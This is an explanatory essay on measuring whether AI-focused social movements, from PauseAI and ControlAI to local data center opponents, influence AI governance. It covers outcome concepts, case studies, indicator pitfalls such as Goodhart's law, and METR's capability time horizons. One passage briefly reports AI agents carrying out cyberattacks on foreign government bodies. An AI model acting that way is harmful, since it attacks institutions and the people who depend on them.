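# Measuring whether movements change how AI is governed: indicators and their limits

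## The movements, their three aims and what counts as success

Several movements are trying to change how companies build artificial intelligence and how governments regulate it. In sociology, a movement means organizations and people who act together over time to change what governments or companies do, and who lack routine access to power. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), a review of the research, counts lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences as movement activity, along with protest marches. It excludes bodies such as the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members have plenty of political power. It also treats public opinion as separate from the movement, so a shift in opinion can count as one of the movement's results. The review's definition covers only movements that work through the state. It has to be slightly wider for AI, because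 many AI campaigners target companies directly.

Some of the groups are only a few years old. Others are labor, climate and civil-liberties organizations that have added AI to their older work.

### The groups and their aims

One group of movements wants limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. PauseAI, which started in 2023 and has organized groups in more than 15 countries, demands a pause in developing these systems, ultimately through a binding international treaty. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes explain that its particular job is to build a constituency of voters whom politicians can see and count. They describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support.

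ControlAI instead starts with legislators, whom its staff brief one by one. Its *Campaign Statement* for the United Kingdom calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. In the United States, ControlAI wants a legal ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far outstrip human abilities, and it helps citizens write to their representatives in support. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the best-known demand of this kind in March 2023, an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the largest models. Three years later, all three organizations signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, as did the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

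Local opponents of data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models, are a second, much more scattered camp. They object to noise, land use, and demand for water and power, and many of them have no view on superintelligence. Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, reported that climate activists were finding new energy in these fights while climate policy stalled. Huq (2026), in *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local*, read the November 2026 election returns as a national, bipartisan reaction against data centers. Building trades unions supply the workers who build the centers, and Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) described blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides.

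Other people contest a particular AI system that has harmed them or might. They include benefit claimants, students, job applicants, and people police arrested after a false facial-recognition match. Legal aid and civil-liberties groups often act with or for them. Organized workers contest AI too. Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, before the company decided in 2018 not to renew it. Since 2021 they have campaigned against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government.

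The boundaries between these camps are moving. Climate activists, civil-rights leaders and national labor unions founded a group called Irreplaceable in August 2026, and on October 20 it led a walkout in 50 US cities and campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that protesters calling for a freeze on AI development outside OpenAI's San Francisco office held signs about water and data centers. The partners listed on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page include a nurses' union, environmental groups and AI safety groups. PauseAI's leaders, however, want some distance. Da Rui and Fournes are wary of groups that build on general anti-AI feeling, and they worry that a movement about catastrophic risk would lose credibility if politicians lumped it in with the data center fights. Treating all these groups as one AI movement with a single score would therefore be a mistake.

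The movements have three aims. Some campaigners want AI development to slow down or stop. Some want communities to have binding legal power over the technology, so that the people who live with a system or a building can refuse it or set terms. Others want to change how people think about AI, including whether they think anyone can steer it. Most groups have more than one of these aims. PauseAI asks for a pause, and its leaders also want to break the belief that the race to build ever stronger AI is inevitable, because they think it discourages people from trying to stop the race. Irreplaceable combines the first two aims by demanding a freeze on the ground that the people, not technology executives, should determine AI's future.

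Whether an event counts as progress depends on the aim. If a town rejects a data center, its residents may have exercised control over their surroundings without slowing AI development.

### One town's data center and the vocabulary of results

Peculiar, Missouri, is one such town, with about 6,000 people, about 20 miles south of Kansas City. In January 2024 its mayor announced a plan by the developer Diode Ventures for a $1.5 billion data center park on 504 acres. To allow it, the city added data centers to the uses its zoning code permitted on light industrial land. Residents put up signs against the project and built a Facebook group of 1,000 people, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Peculiar officials in Missouri remove data centers from ordinance*. A woman from Chesterton, Indiana, who had fought off a similar project, lent them her campaign materials.

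The aldermen, the city's elected council, first voted for a temporary halt in a packed chamber (Bassett, 2024, *Peculiar places 100-day moratorium on data centers*). At their October hearing, 13 members of the public spoke against the project. The aldermen then voted unanimously to remove data centers from the list of permitted uses.

The signs, the Facebook group and the speeches are *outputs*, which the movement itself produced. The October vote is an *outcome*, a change outside the movement, because aldermen cast the votes and residents could not. The vote changed a rule rather than refusing a permit; Diode confirmed that it had no active application before the city.

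If someone adds Peculiar to a national tally of blocked projects, the tally is an *indicator*, something countable that serves as evidence of an outcome nobody can observe directly. That outcome might be how much say residents have over what companies build near them, or how much computing power the industry will have to do without. The same entry could be decent evidence for one and poor evidence for the other.

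A harder question is the *counterfactual*, or what the aldermen would have done if nobody had organized. According to Bassett's report *Peculiar unanimously kills data center*, Alderman Robert Wells read a statement saying that city staff had misled the elected officials by wrongly comparing data centers to computer manufacturing and leaving out how much water and power they need. Alderman John Shatto apologized to the audience and made the same complaint. Taken at face value, these statements suggest that the aldermen might have changed course once they learned what they had approved, even without protest.

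But somebody had to make the aldermen look again, and residents had been raising objections in public meetings for months. The mayor, who wanted the project, also complained that the aldermen were feeling pressure from a "boisterous and ill-informed group". He had no reason to flatter the campaigners, although he did have a reason to portray the aldermen as giving in to pressure rather than facts.

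Saying that the residents stopped the data center is *attribution*, the claim that a particular actor caused a change, usually with some idea of how much of the change they caused. Ledonne made roughly this claim in the local television report *Peculiar reverses zoning for data center after cries from neighbors*, writing that city leaders had listened to their citizens. *Contribution* is the weaker claim that the residents were one of several causes that together produced the vote. The evidence from Peculiar supports contribution fairly well. Attribution would require knowing what the aldermen would have done without the residents' opposition, which nobody knows.

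### Acceptance and new advantages

The classic account of what counts as success for a movement comes from the sociologist William Gamson, who studied 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945. He scored each group on two outcomes. *Acceptance* meant that its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent. *New advantages* meant that those people got what the group had asked for. More than twenty years after Gamson's book appeared, Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, still considered it perhaps the most systematic study of the question.

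Gamson found that groups with a single demand did better than groups with many. Centralized, bureaucratic groups without internal factions did better than loose or quarrelsome ones, and groups that used disruptive tactics, even violence, did better than those that did not. He appended his data to the book, and other researchers reanalyzed them. Several confirmed the main results at least in part, but Jack Goldstone cast serious doubt on them and argued that the political setting mattered more than anything the groups controlled. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward disputed the finding about organization, arguing that poor people's movements win by disruption and that building a strong organization gets in the way.

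The two scores need not agree, and the mixed cases are the interesting ones. As Suh (2012) explains in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, authorities may grant what a movement wants while shutting its people out of the decision, or may invite them in and grant nothing. Gamson named the latter co-optation. (He called the former preemption, which has nothing to do with the legal preemption by which a state overrides a town's rules.)

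ControlAI's British campaign shows how the scheme applies to a challenger that is still active. More than a hundred parliamentarians have signed its statement, and the group has presented a full draft bill to the prime minister's office. Few challengers gain that much acceptance so quickly. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an evaluation that recommends further funding, also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a government bill in the Commons. The new advantage would be binding regulation, which the government has promised and the campaign is still asking it to deliver. So far, the campaign has gained acceptance without new advantages. It is too early to call this co-optation, because Gamson could look back on challengers' whole careers, while the British campaign began only in December 2024.

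Researchers have largely moved away from both of his measures. Amenta and colleagues point out that acceptance reveals little in democracies, which generally recognize challengers anyway. New advantages work well as a test when a movement has one overriding political goal, such as votes for women or a ban on alcohol. The test is misleading when a movement's program is broad or distant, because a group can miss its stated goal and still win a great deal for the people it represents.

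PauseAI has the one clear demand that Gamson's test requires, but da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument. They write that the goal is to prevent catastrophe and that they would back a better instrument if one emerged. If governments adopted strict safety rules but no pause, an observer who judged PauseAI by its demand would record a failure, though its leaders might reasonably disagree.

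### Collective goods

In 1999 Edwin Amenta and Michael Young proposed instead judging a movement by whether it had won *collective goods*, benefits that reach a whole group and can't easily be withheld from members who took no part. Examples include a public pension, clean air and a more respectful official name for a minority. The zoning change in Peculiar is another, because it protects neighbors equally whether or not they went to meetings.

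The standard example is the Townsend movement, which campaigned in the United States in the 1930s for a generous pension for old people. Its plan never passed, but Congress enacted Social Security in 1935, and Suh follows Amenta's research in treating that law as a response to the cause the movement had raised. The movement failed to win its own program but had a considerable effect by the collective-goods standard. A campaign for a pause on AI could similarly fail to win a pause but lead to a body of safety law that would not otherwise exist.

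Amenta and colleagues also rank the collective goods a movement can win. The highest are gains that give a group lasting leverage over later decisions, such as the right to vote. Next are policies that keep delivering benefits until somebody ends them, and the lowest are one-time gestures meant to reassure an audience. This ranking matters for the aim of community control. When aldermen remove one use from a zoning code, residents gain a policy that a later board can reverse by vote. A standing legal right to approve or refuse such projects would rank highest, because it would also strengthen every later campaign.

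This measure requires deciding whose good counts, and in disputes over AI that decision is seldom neutral. Peculiar's mayor thought the project might have helped the town "in areas of great need", and construction workers who would have built it lost work. A pause on frontier AI would affect everyone, and people disagree sharply about whether it would be a benefit. A researcher can avoid this choice by asking only whether the group the movement claims to represent received what the movement describes as a benefit. That keeps the measurement separate from the argument over whether the movement is right, but it lets the movement define the benefit.

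A group may also receive a collective good that its movement did not cause. Suh cites a study by Sarah Soule and colleagues of the American women's movement from 1956 to 1979, when support in Congress for women's issues seemed to follow the movement's activity. The researchers found the relationship spurious, because the growing number of women in paid work had helped both the movement and the legislation. Something similar could easily happen with AI if a company delays a model, or a utility turns down a data center, because of cost or engineering problems that also prompted protests.

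A movement can also leave its own side worse off. Amenta and colleagues list repression and heavier policing among the backlashes that movements have provoked. Suh adds countermovements, such as the campaign against abortion that grew in response to campaigns for abortion rights in the 1960s and 1970s. It is hard to say whether AI campaigners have provoked a similar backlash. Technology investors and companies, including Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Meta, have founded super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections, to help elect candidates friendly to AI. These look like a well-funded countermovement, but the industry may have moved first in election spending. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes the committees that favor regulation as a counter to the industry's. Companies facing new legislation would also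 have had reason to spend on elections even if there had been no protests.

### Influence at four stages

Later researchers mostly assess a movement's influence at each stage of making a law, instead of giving a single verdict. They ask whether the movement made a difference to *agenda setting* (whether legislators take up the issue), *content* (how strong the bill is), *passage* (whether enough legislators vote for it) and *implementation* (whether officials carry it out year after year).

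This scheme is more forgiving than Gamson's and more exact. In the studies that Amenta and colleagues review, protest has the most influence at the agenda stage and less afterwards. Suh gives a plausible reason. Disruption can force an issue onto the agenda, but passing and implementing a law takes patient negotiation with insiders. PauseAI's leaders have arrived at a similar division of labor, in which their organization supplies public pressure and groups such as ControlAI supply the briefings and drafts.

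Under this scheme, ControlAI's British record consists of agenda setting (the two Lords debates) and an attempt at content (the Commons amendment). *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says the group's work led to those debates and to hearings in the Canadian Parliament, but this attribution comes from the party with the strongest interest in making it. Data center opponents have reached passage, the third of the four stages, with a statewide moratorium in New York. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) describes that as a sign of how quickly they were winning.

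Political scientists built the scheme for legislation, and it fits a company's decision to withdraw a product poorly. It also doesn't show who caused a stage to be reached. A bill on AI may pass because a movement demanded it, because a scandal frightened legislators, or because an industry wanted one national rule instead of fifty state rules. Researchers can use the stages to decide where to look for influence, but they still have to establish what caused the change.

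### Forty-three contested AI systems

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) assembled the broadest collection of evidence on such disputes in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a study presented at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public archive of things that have gone wrong with AI, for words such as "protest", "petition", "lawsuit" and "strike", and found 296 results. They added cases from news coverage and two earlier academic collections, and had 87 candidates after removing duplicates.

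To qualify, a case needed identifiable people "from below" who took concrete action and made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority "from above". Manifestos, scholarly critiques and general online complaints did not qualify. The researchers added cases until they learned nothing new from further ones, and ended with 43. One researcher coded them all and two others each checked half. They disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and settled these by gathering more.

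They sorted what happened into four types of outcome, and one case can have several:

- *Individual* outcomes give something back to the people harmed, such as restored benefits, a corrected grade or money.
- *System-level* outcomes change the AI system itself, by repair or by abandonment.
- *Structural* outcomes reach past the one system to laws, policies or the way an organization runs a service.
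- *Minimal or unresolved* outcomes are symbolic gestures, no change at all, or disputes that are still going on.

These types of success have no fixed order. Families sued Character.AI, blaming its chatbots for harm to teenagers. The company stopped offering open-ended chats to minors before any of those lawsuits had ended, so a structural change came before any individual remedy.

In August 2020 an algorithm from Ofqual, England's exam regulator, lowered nearly 40 percent of the A-level grades that teachers had given, and pupils at state schools suffered most. British universities use A-level grades to admit students. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the system "robust". Students protested, lawyers threatened to sue, and within days the government dropped the algorithm and went back to the teachers' grades.

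The pause letter of March 2023 asked AI developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no developer paused.

Both campaigns had plenty of publicity and well-placed supporters, so those cannot explain the difference. Pi and colleagues point instead to the harms and demands involved. In the grading case, one regulator's decision had already harmed identifiable people, and the government had an easy alternative in the teachers' grades. The harms in the pause letter were still in the future, people disputed who would be responsible for them, and the demand went against the commercial direction of an entire industry.

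The explanation is persuasive, but the two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Other cases in the same collection help a little. In 2019, San Francisco's supervisors voted eight to one to ban the city's own use of facial recognition before it had spread. The residents of Peculiar, a case listed under abandonment, were also objecting to something that did not yet exist. So a campaign against a future harm can succeed. In both cases, unlike that of the pause letter, a single public body had the power to grant the demand, with consequences its members could accept. This is discouraging for the aim of slowing AI development, since no one body has such power over all the companies and countries involved.

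Pi and colleagues classify the pause letter's outcomes as minimal, although their summary says it set off discussion of regulation and safety auditing throughout 2023. The four-stage scheme would count that as influence on the agenda, provided the letter caused the discussion. Their four types of outcome do not include an effect on the agenda alone, so a movement that mainly gets people talking will look less successful in their table than under the four-stage scheme.

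Sixteen of the 43 cases are coded as abandonment, but this does not mean that more than a third of such campaigns succeed. Pi and colleagues chose cases for variety and depth, and they say that public sources favor high-profile disputes over quieter ones. A complaint that a company ignored and no journalist or court took up had little chance of entering the collection, which probably makes contestation look more effective than it is. The two earlier collections are biased in the same direction because they were partly about institutions' decisions to discontinue an algorithm, and so selected for successful outcomes. There is also some bias in the other direction, since a firm that quietly fixes a problem after a private letter leaves no public trace.

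Pi and colleagues name visibility among the factors that help a campaign, but they could not compare visible campaigns with obscure ones, because nearly every case they collected was visible, or they would not have found it. The study is a good guide to how these disputes unfold and the different ways they end, but not to how likely each outcome is.

The Idaho case *K.W. v. Armstrong* shows better than any of the definitions how long the last stage can take. In 2012 the American Civil Liberties Union sued Idaho's health department over the formula that set care budgets for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. The state answered that the formula was a trade secret. The plaintiffs shifted their challenge from the formula to procedure, arguing that the state had cut people's support without giving them a meaningful way to contest the cuts. This argument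 succeeded, and a settlement in 2017 required the department to replace the budget tool and improve the right of appeal.

Eight years later it had still not fully done so. In March 2025 a court found the department in civil contempt and appointed a special master, an outside official, to oversee compliance. By 2026, fourteen years after the suit began, the work was still unfinished. A researcher who had ended their study in 2017 would have recorded new advantages, a collective good for every Idahoan who depends on the program, and a structural reform.

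## What makes an indicator credible

In the sixteen months to May 5, 2026, ControlAI persuaded 125 British lawmakers to sign its statement on superintelligence. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* uses this count to argue that the group deserves more money. The count could also be evidence that Britain has moved closer to binding regulation, but it does well on some of the tests social scientists apply to any indicator and badly on others.

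### Testing a count

An indicator is *valid* if it tracks the outcome that people use it to show. If lawmakers' signatures are a valid sign of coming legislation, campaigns that collect many signatures should tend to get their laws. In Britain, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign got 412 members of Parliament (MPs), 64 percent of the House of Commons, to sign a motion for a climate law, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, three and a half years after the campaign began. Zero Hour, another British climate campaign, has signed up 246 parliamentarians since 2020 and is still campaigning for its bill. The evaluators compared ControlAI with these and six other campaigns, all well known and fairly successful, so their comparison can't show how often campaigns collect signatures and get nothing.

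*Reliability* means that two people counting separately would reach the same number. In February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms AI already causes, led a march past technology companies' offices in London. PauseAI UK estimated attendance at about 300, and Pull the Plug at 500. Both estimates could be honest, because people came and went and no one could see the whole crowd at once. ControlAI's count is more reliable because the group publishes supporters' names. Counts of blocked data centers are less reliable because trackers disagree about what to count.

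A count also needs a *baseline*, its value before the campaign started. A statement that a group has just written always has a baseline of zero, so every such campaign appears to have created all of its support. The number of lawmakers who already held the view would be a more useful baseline. The evaluators report that when ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator in the world, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but others may have shared the worry without anyone asking them to sign.

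The *denominator*, the total against which a count is judged, is easy to get wrong. The evaluators put ControlAI's 125 signatories at about 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two houses at Westminster. But 32 of the signatories sit in the devolved legislatures, such as the Scottish Parliament, whose members the total apparently leaves out. The 93 Westminster signatories make up about 6.6 percent of that total, so the error slightly overstates the campaign's support.

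*Sensitivity* is whether the indicator moves when the outcome changes by a realistic amount. A running total of signatures rises when a lawmaker signs but usually doesn't fall when one loses interest. The Conservative Environment Network, one of the comparison campaigns, counts its current members instead, and its count of MPs fell from more than 130 to 49 after the 2024 election. Because it can fall, this count is more informative than a running total. Whether a law has passed can also be an insensitive indicator, because the answer can stay "no" for years while support grows or collapses.

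It also matters who does the counting. The evaluation's two writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. Their data came from ControlAI's reports, website and staff, and ControlAI could comment on the draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism. The lack of an independent counter matters little for the signatures, since outsiders can check the names. It matters more for the claim that 48.5 percent of the lawmakers ControlAI met went on to sign, because only ControlAI knows whom it met. To their credit, the evaluators left out of that rate lawmakers who had signed without a meeting or already supported the cause. Dividing 125 signatures by the roughly 160 meetings would have given 78 percent.

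### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The remaining test is *resistance to gaming*, which an indicator passes if people can raise its value only by producing more of the outcome.

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Goodhart's law is often shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued, in what is now called Campbell's law, that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In school testing, one of his examples, scores are a fair guide to what pupils know under ordinary teaching, but once scores become the goal, they become a worse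 guide and the teaching gets worse too.

"Lawmakers signed up" could also become a less credible indicator if a funder paid a campaign for each signature. Staff would sensibly start with the easiest people to recruit, such as members of devolved legislatures, who have no vote on a Westminster bill, and retired politicians in the House of Lords. They might also soften the wording. They would have little reason to go back to a lawmaker who had already signed, even though a second conversation might lead to a speech or a vote. Without anyone lying, the total would rise and each signature would be weaker evidence that the lawmaker would do anything.

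ControlAI's count shows some signs of this risk. A quarter of the signatories sit in devolved legislatures, and ControlAI tells MPs and peers that a quick email is enough to join the list. But signing means endorsing a warning about extinction, which many politicians would find embarrassing. ControlAI has also since asked for more, publishing a letter in September 2026 that urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to ban the building of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, including 15 former ministers (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That is fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May, as one would expect of a harder request. ControlAI would have had no reason to publish this smaller number if it cared only about its headline count.

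### What movements report about themselves

Open letters produce the largest numbers but probably the weakest evidence. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence has more than 100,000 signatures, but signing takes a minute and commits nobody to anything. Elon Musk signed the institute's 2023 pause letter and launched an AI company, xAI, within months.

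A letter with fewer but better-placed signatories can matter more than one with many. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published a letter, signed by about 60 British politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without first letting the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examine it. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have had other reasons, but this change in its behaviour is much closer to an outcome than the 60 signatures are.

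Membership figures depend on how a group defines a member. Da Rui and Fournes describe PauseAI as a community of thousands of supporters and volunteers. In the United Kingdom, about 20 people give the organization more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 will fairly reliably turn up when asked. PauseAI UK hopes to reach 10,000 dedicated volunteers, defined as people who give five hours a month, including time at events. Because the figure of 20 counts only behind-the-scenes work, comparing it directly with the 10,000 target would overstate the growth.

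A large audience can produce a much smaller result, as ControlAI's mailing list shows. It has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them British. The roughly 50,000 British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, and the evaluators estimate that the emails by themselves produced between five and ten signatures.

Da Rui and Fournes draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A membership total measures only numbers. Hours given, or the share of members who respond to a request, would give some indication of commitment, but groups publish those figures less often.

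Turnout has a similar problem. PauseAI UK has described its protests as doubling in size about every seven months, but that trend depends heavily on the February 2026 march. Roughly half the marchers came with Pull the Plug, so perhaps 150 were there to demand a pause. The organizers think this estimate is a little low, because some people supported both causes, and they accept that nobody should take the seven months literally. They also explain that a protest in February 2025 was small because its main organizer was busy and put less work into it. This candid explanation weakens the indicator, because if attendance depends on how many hours staff put in, a larger march is partly a sign of a larger staff, not just of more people worrying about AI.

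Descriptions without numbers can mislead more than bad numbers do. When PauseAI UK screened a documentary in Parliament in October 2025 about a failed Californian AI bill, two MPs, one peer and four or five parliamentary staff came. Described without those figures, the screening sounds like a sizable event.

Media mentions are hard to interpret, even though they are easy to count. The *Wall Street Journal* and *MIT Technology Review* covered the February march, which is impressive for an event with 300 people. But the number of articles about a group depends on how much journalists are writing about AI in general, so it makes more sense to measure mentions as a share of all AI articles published that month. Mentions also don't measure whether readers changed their minds, and opinion polls are better evidence of that.

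### From a signature to a binding law

A briefing is an output, while a lawmaker's signature is a small outcome. The signature is also an indicator of a much larger outcome, a law, but several steps separate the two. The evaluators describe ControlAI's method as a funnel that runs from outreach to a briefing, a signature, a public statement and action in Parliament. After that, a law normally needs the government's support and then enough votes to pass.

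The evidence that briefings produce signatures is good, although ControlAI supplied it. About half of the previously uncommitted lawmakers who took a meeting signed. They had agreed to meet, so the rate would probably be lower if other lawmakers were briefed.

There is also decent evidence that some signatories act. In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked with him on the amendment, which 11 MPs co-sponsored. The peer who opened a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* thanked ControlAI for its support. On November 19, Ben Lake, another signatory, was due to lead the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first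 Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Lake had used PauseAI UK's notes for a speech in an earlier debate, so both groups can count him as a success.

These are a handful of people out of 125. The share of signatories who did anything after signing would be a far better indicator than the total number of signatures, and fairly easy to compile from parliamentary records.

A campaign needs very few signatures to get a bill introduced. On September 8 Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence that ControlAI had drawn up, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. He used a procedure that lets a single backbencher make a short case for a new law, so he didn't need the other 124 signatories. The firm notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law because they lack time and government support. One example is an earlier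 AI bill by the Conservative peer Lord Holmes. The entry in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records its introduction on March 4, 2025, and no activity after that day.

The missing step is the government's support. Ministers said Sobel's bill was not the right approach, though Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that they were open to narrower measures on national security. They also rejected an emergency shutdown power, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). When Lord Goldsmith, who had signed the September letter, asked what the government was discussing with other countries, it restated its policy of leaving most AI to existing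 regulators, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the Labour Party's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

About half of the 93 Westminster signatories sit in the Commons, or roughly 46 of 650 MPs. That is too few to pass a bill the government opposes, and a government that supports a bill can normally rely on its own party's MPs. The signatures therefore matter mainly if they help to change ministers' minds, and ministers mostly hear from other people. The evaluators found at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

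On October 19 the UK government proposed its own amendment to the cybersecurity bill, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. On November 30 the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI and four proposed international guardrails, which included independent checks on developers but not a ban on superintelligence.

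In this record, only the timing ties the change in policy to the number of signatures. In a parliamentary hearing that day, transcribed by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham traced the intervention to conversations with AI companies, the AI Security Institute and other leaders. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, remarked that the principles echoed a report he and his colleagues had published two weeks earlier. Breese links the pressure on the government to a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic and to AI agents' cyberattacks on government bodies abroad. Burnham's account doesn't rule out the campaign's influence, because a prime minister has good reason to credit officials ahead of lobbyists.

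### Leading and lagging indicators

A *leading indicator* changes before the outcome does, and a *lagging indicator* changes with it or afterwards. Laws and company decisions are lagging indicators. Signatures, membership and turnout are supposed to be leading ones, and movements reasonably track them because they are available within weeks, while a law may take years. A group can also control activities such as how many briefings it holds, so they are a fairer basis for judging its staff than events like the fall of a government or a rival country's release of a new model, which would mostly measure luck.

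The best argument for these early measures is that a movement may need to build capacity before it can get results. Da Rui and Fournes expect a pause to become possible only after some triggering event. They cite Mark and Paul Engler's idea of a "moment of the whirlwind", a sudden surge of participation that briefly makes an unlikely demand achievable, and argue that a movement can use such an opening only if it has already built its capacity. If they are right, outcomes will stay near zero until the opening comes, and a funder who waits for results before giving will not have helped build that capacity.

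September 2026 was a modest test of this idea. Public alarm about AI rose sharply, and ControlAI had a draft bill, an MP willing to introduce it and dozens of lawmakers ready to back it by name. The earlier signatures turned out to be a fair guide to how many politicians would take a further step, but a poor guide to what the government would do.

The objection to output measures is that they reward activity. A group that funders judge by its briefings will hold more of them, whether or not the people it briefs have any influence. The argument that openings are rare makes this worse, because a movement that is always preparing for one can never be shown to have failed. PauseAI could partly answer the objection by stating in advance what its capacity should produce, such as how many volunteers will contact their MPs within a week of a serious AI incident, and publishing the result after the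 next incident.

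## Slowing AI development: which speed, compared with what

In the autumn of 2026, a campaigner could have argued that AI development had begun to slow, because OpenAI had shelved a model it planned to release in October and said it had paused some of its training. A critic could have answered that development had never been faster, because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in November that the length of software task the models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Both would have had their facts right, but the campaigner would have been describing one company's decisions, and the critic how quickly AI models were becoming more capable.

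### Four claims about speed

People who say that AI is slowing down may mean any of four things:

- *Progress is slower than before.* Models improved less this year than last year.
- *Progress is slower than it would have been.* Models improved less than they would have if nobody had intervened, which is a claim about the counterfactual.
- *A release was late.* The public got a particular model later than its developer had planned.
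- *There is a ceiling.* Companies or governments have set a level of capability that developers may not pass, either permanently or until they meet some condition.

Any of these can be true without the others. A ceiling far above today's models does not slow developers until they get near it, and a company can hold back a finished model while it trains the next one.

Progress can even speed up and still be slower than it would have been without a campaign. Suppose the time horizon, METR's measure of task length, used to double every seven months and now doubles every 3.6 months, but would have doubled every three months if nobody had campaigned. (METR measured the first two figures; the third is invented for the example.) Over a year the horizon grows tenfold, compared with a little over threefold at the old pace. Without the campaign, it would have grown sixteenfold and passed the tenfold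 mark after ten months. The campaign therefore delayed the tenfold mark by two months, but a chart of the horizon would show only acceleration.

The most important comparison for judging a movement is between how fast AI development went and how fast it would have gone without the movement. A chip shortage could make development slower this year than last year even if campaigners had achieved nothing. Most published indicators, however, compare the present with the past.

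### What a time horizon measures

METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work alone.

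METR finds each model's horizon by fitting a curve to its results. In the version METR (2026) set out in March, the chance that a model completes a task is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

METR's original data showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, as METR (2026) noted when it expanded its task set in January. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the doubling time of 3.6 months. It also finds that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On this indicator, progress in 2026 was clearly no slower than before.

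The full title of their update adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that human times for long tasks are slow to collect. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work, and in January METR had human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Another reason is that much research work has no answer a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models came closer to the required standard than those of a year earlier, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

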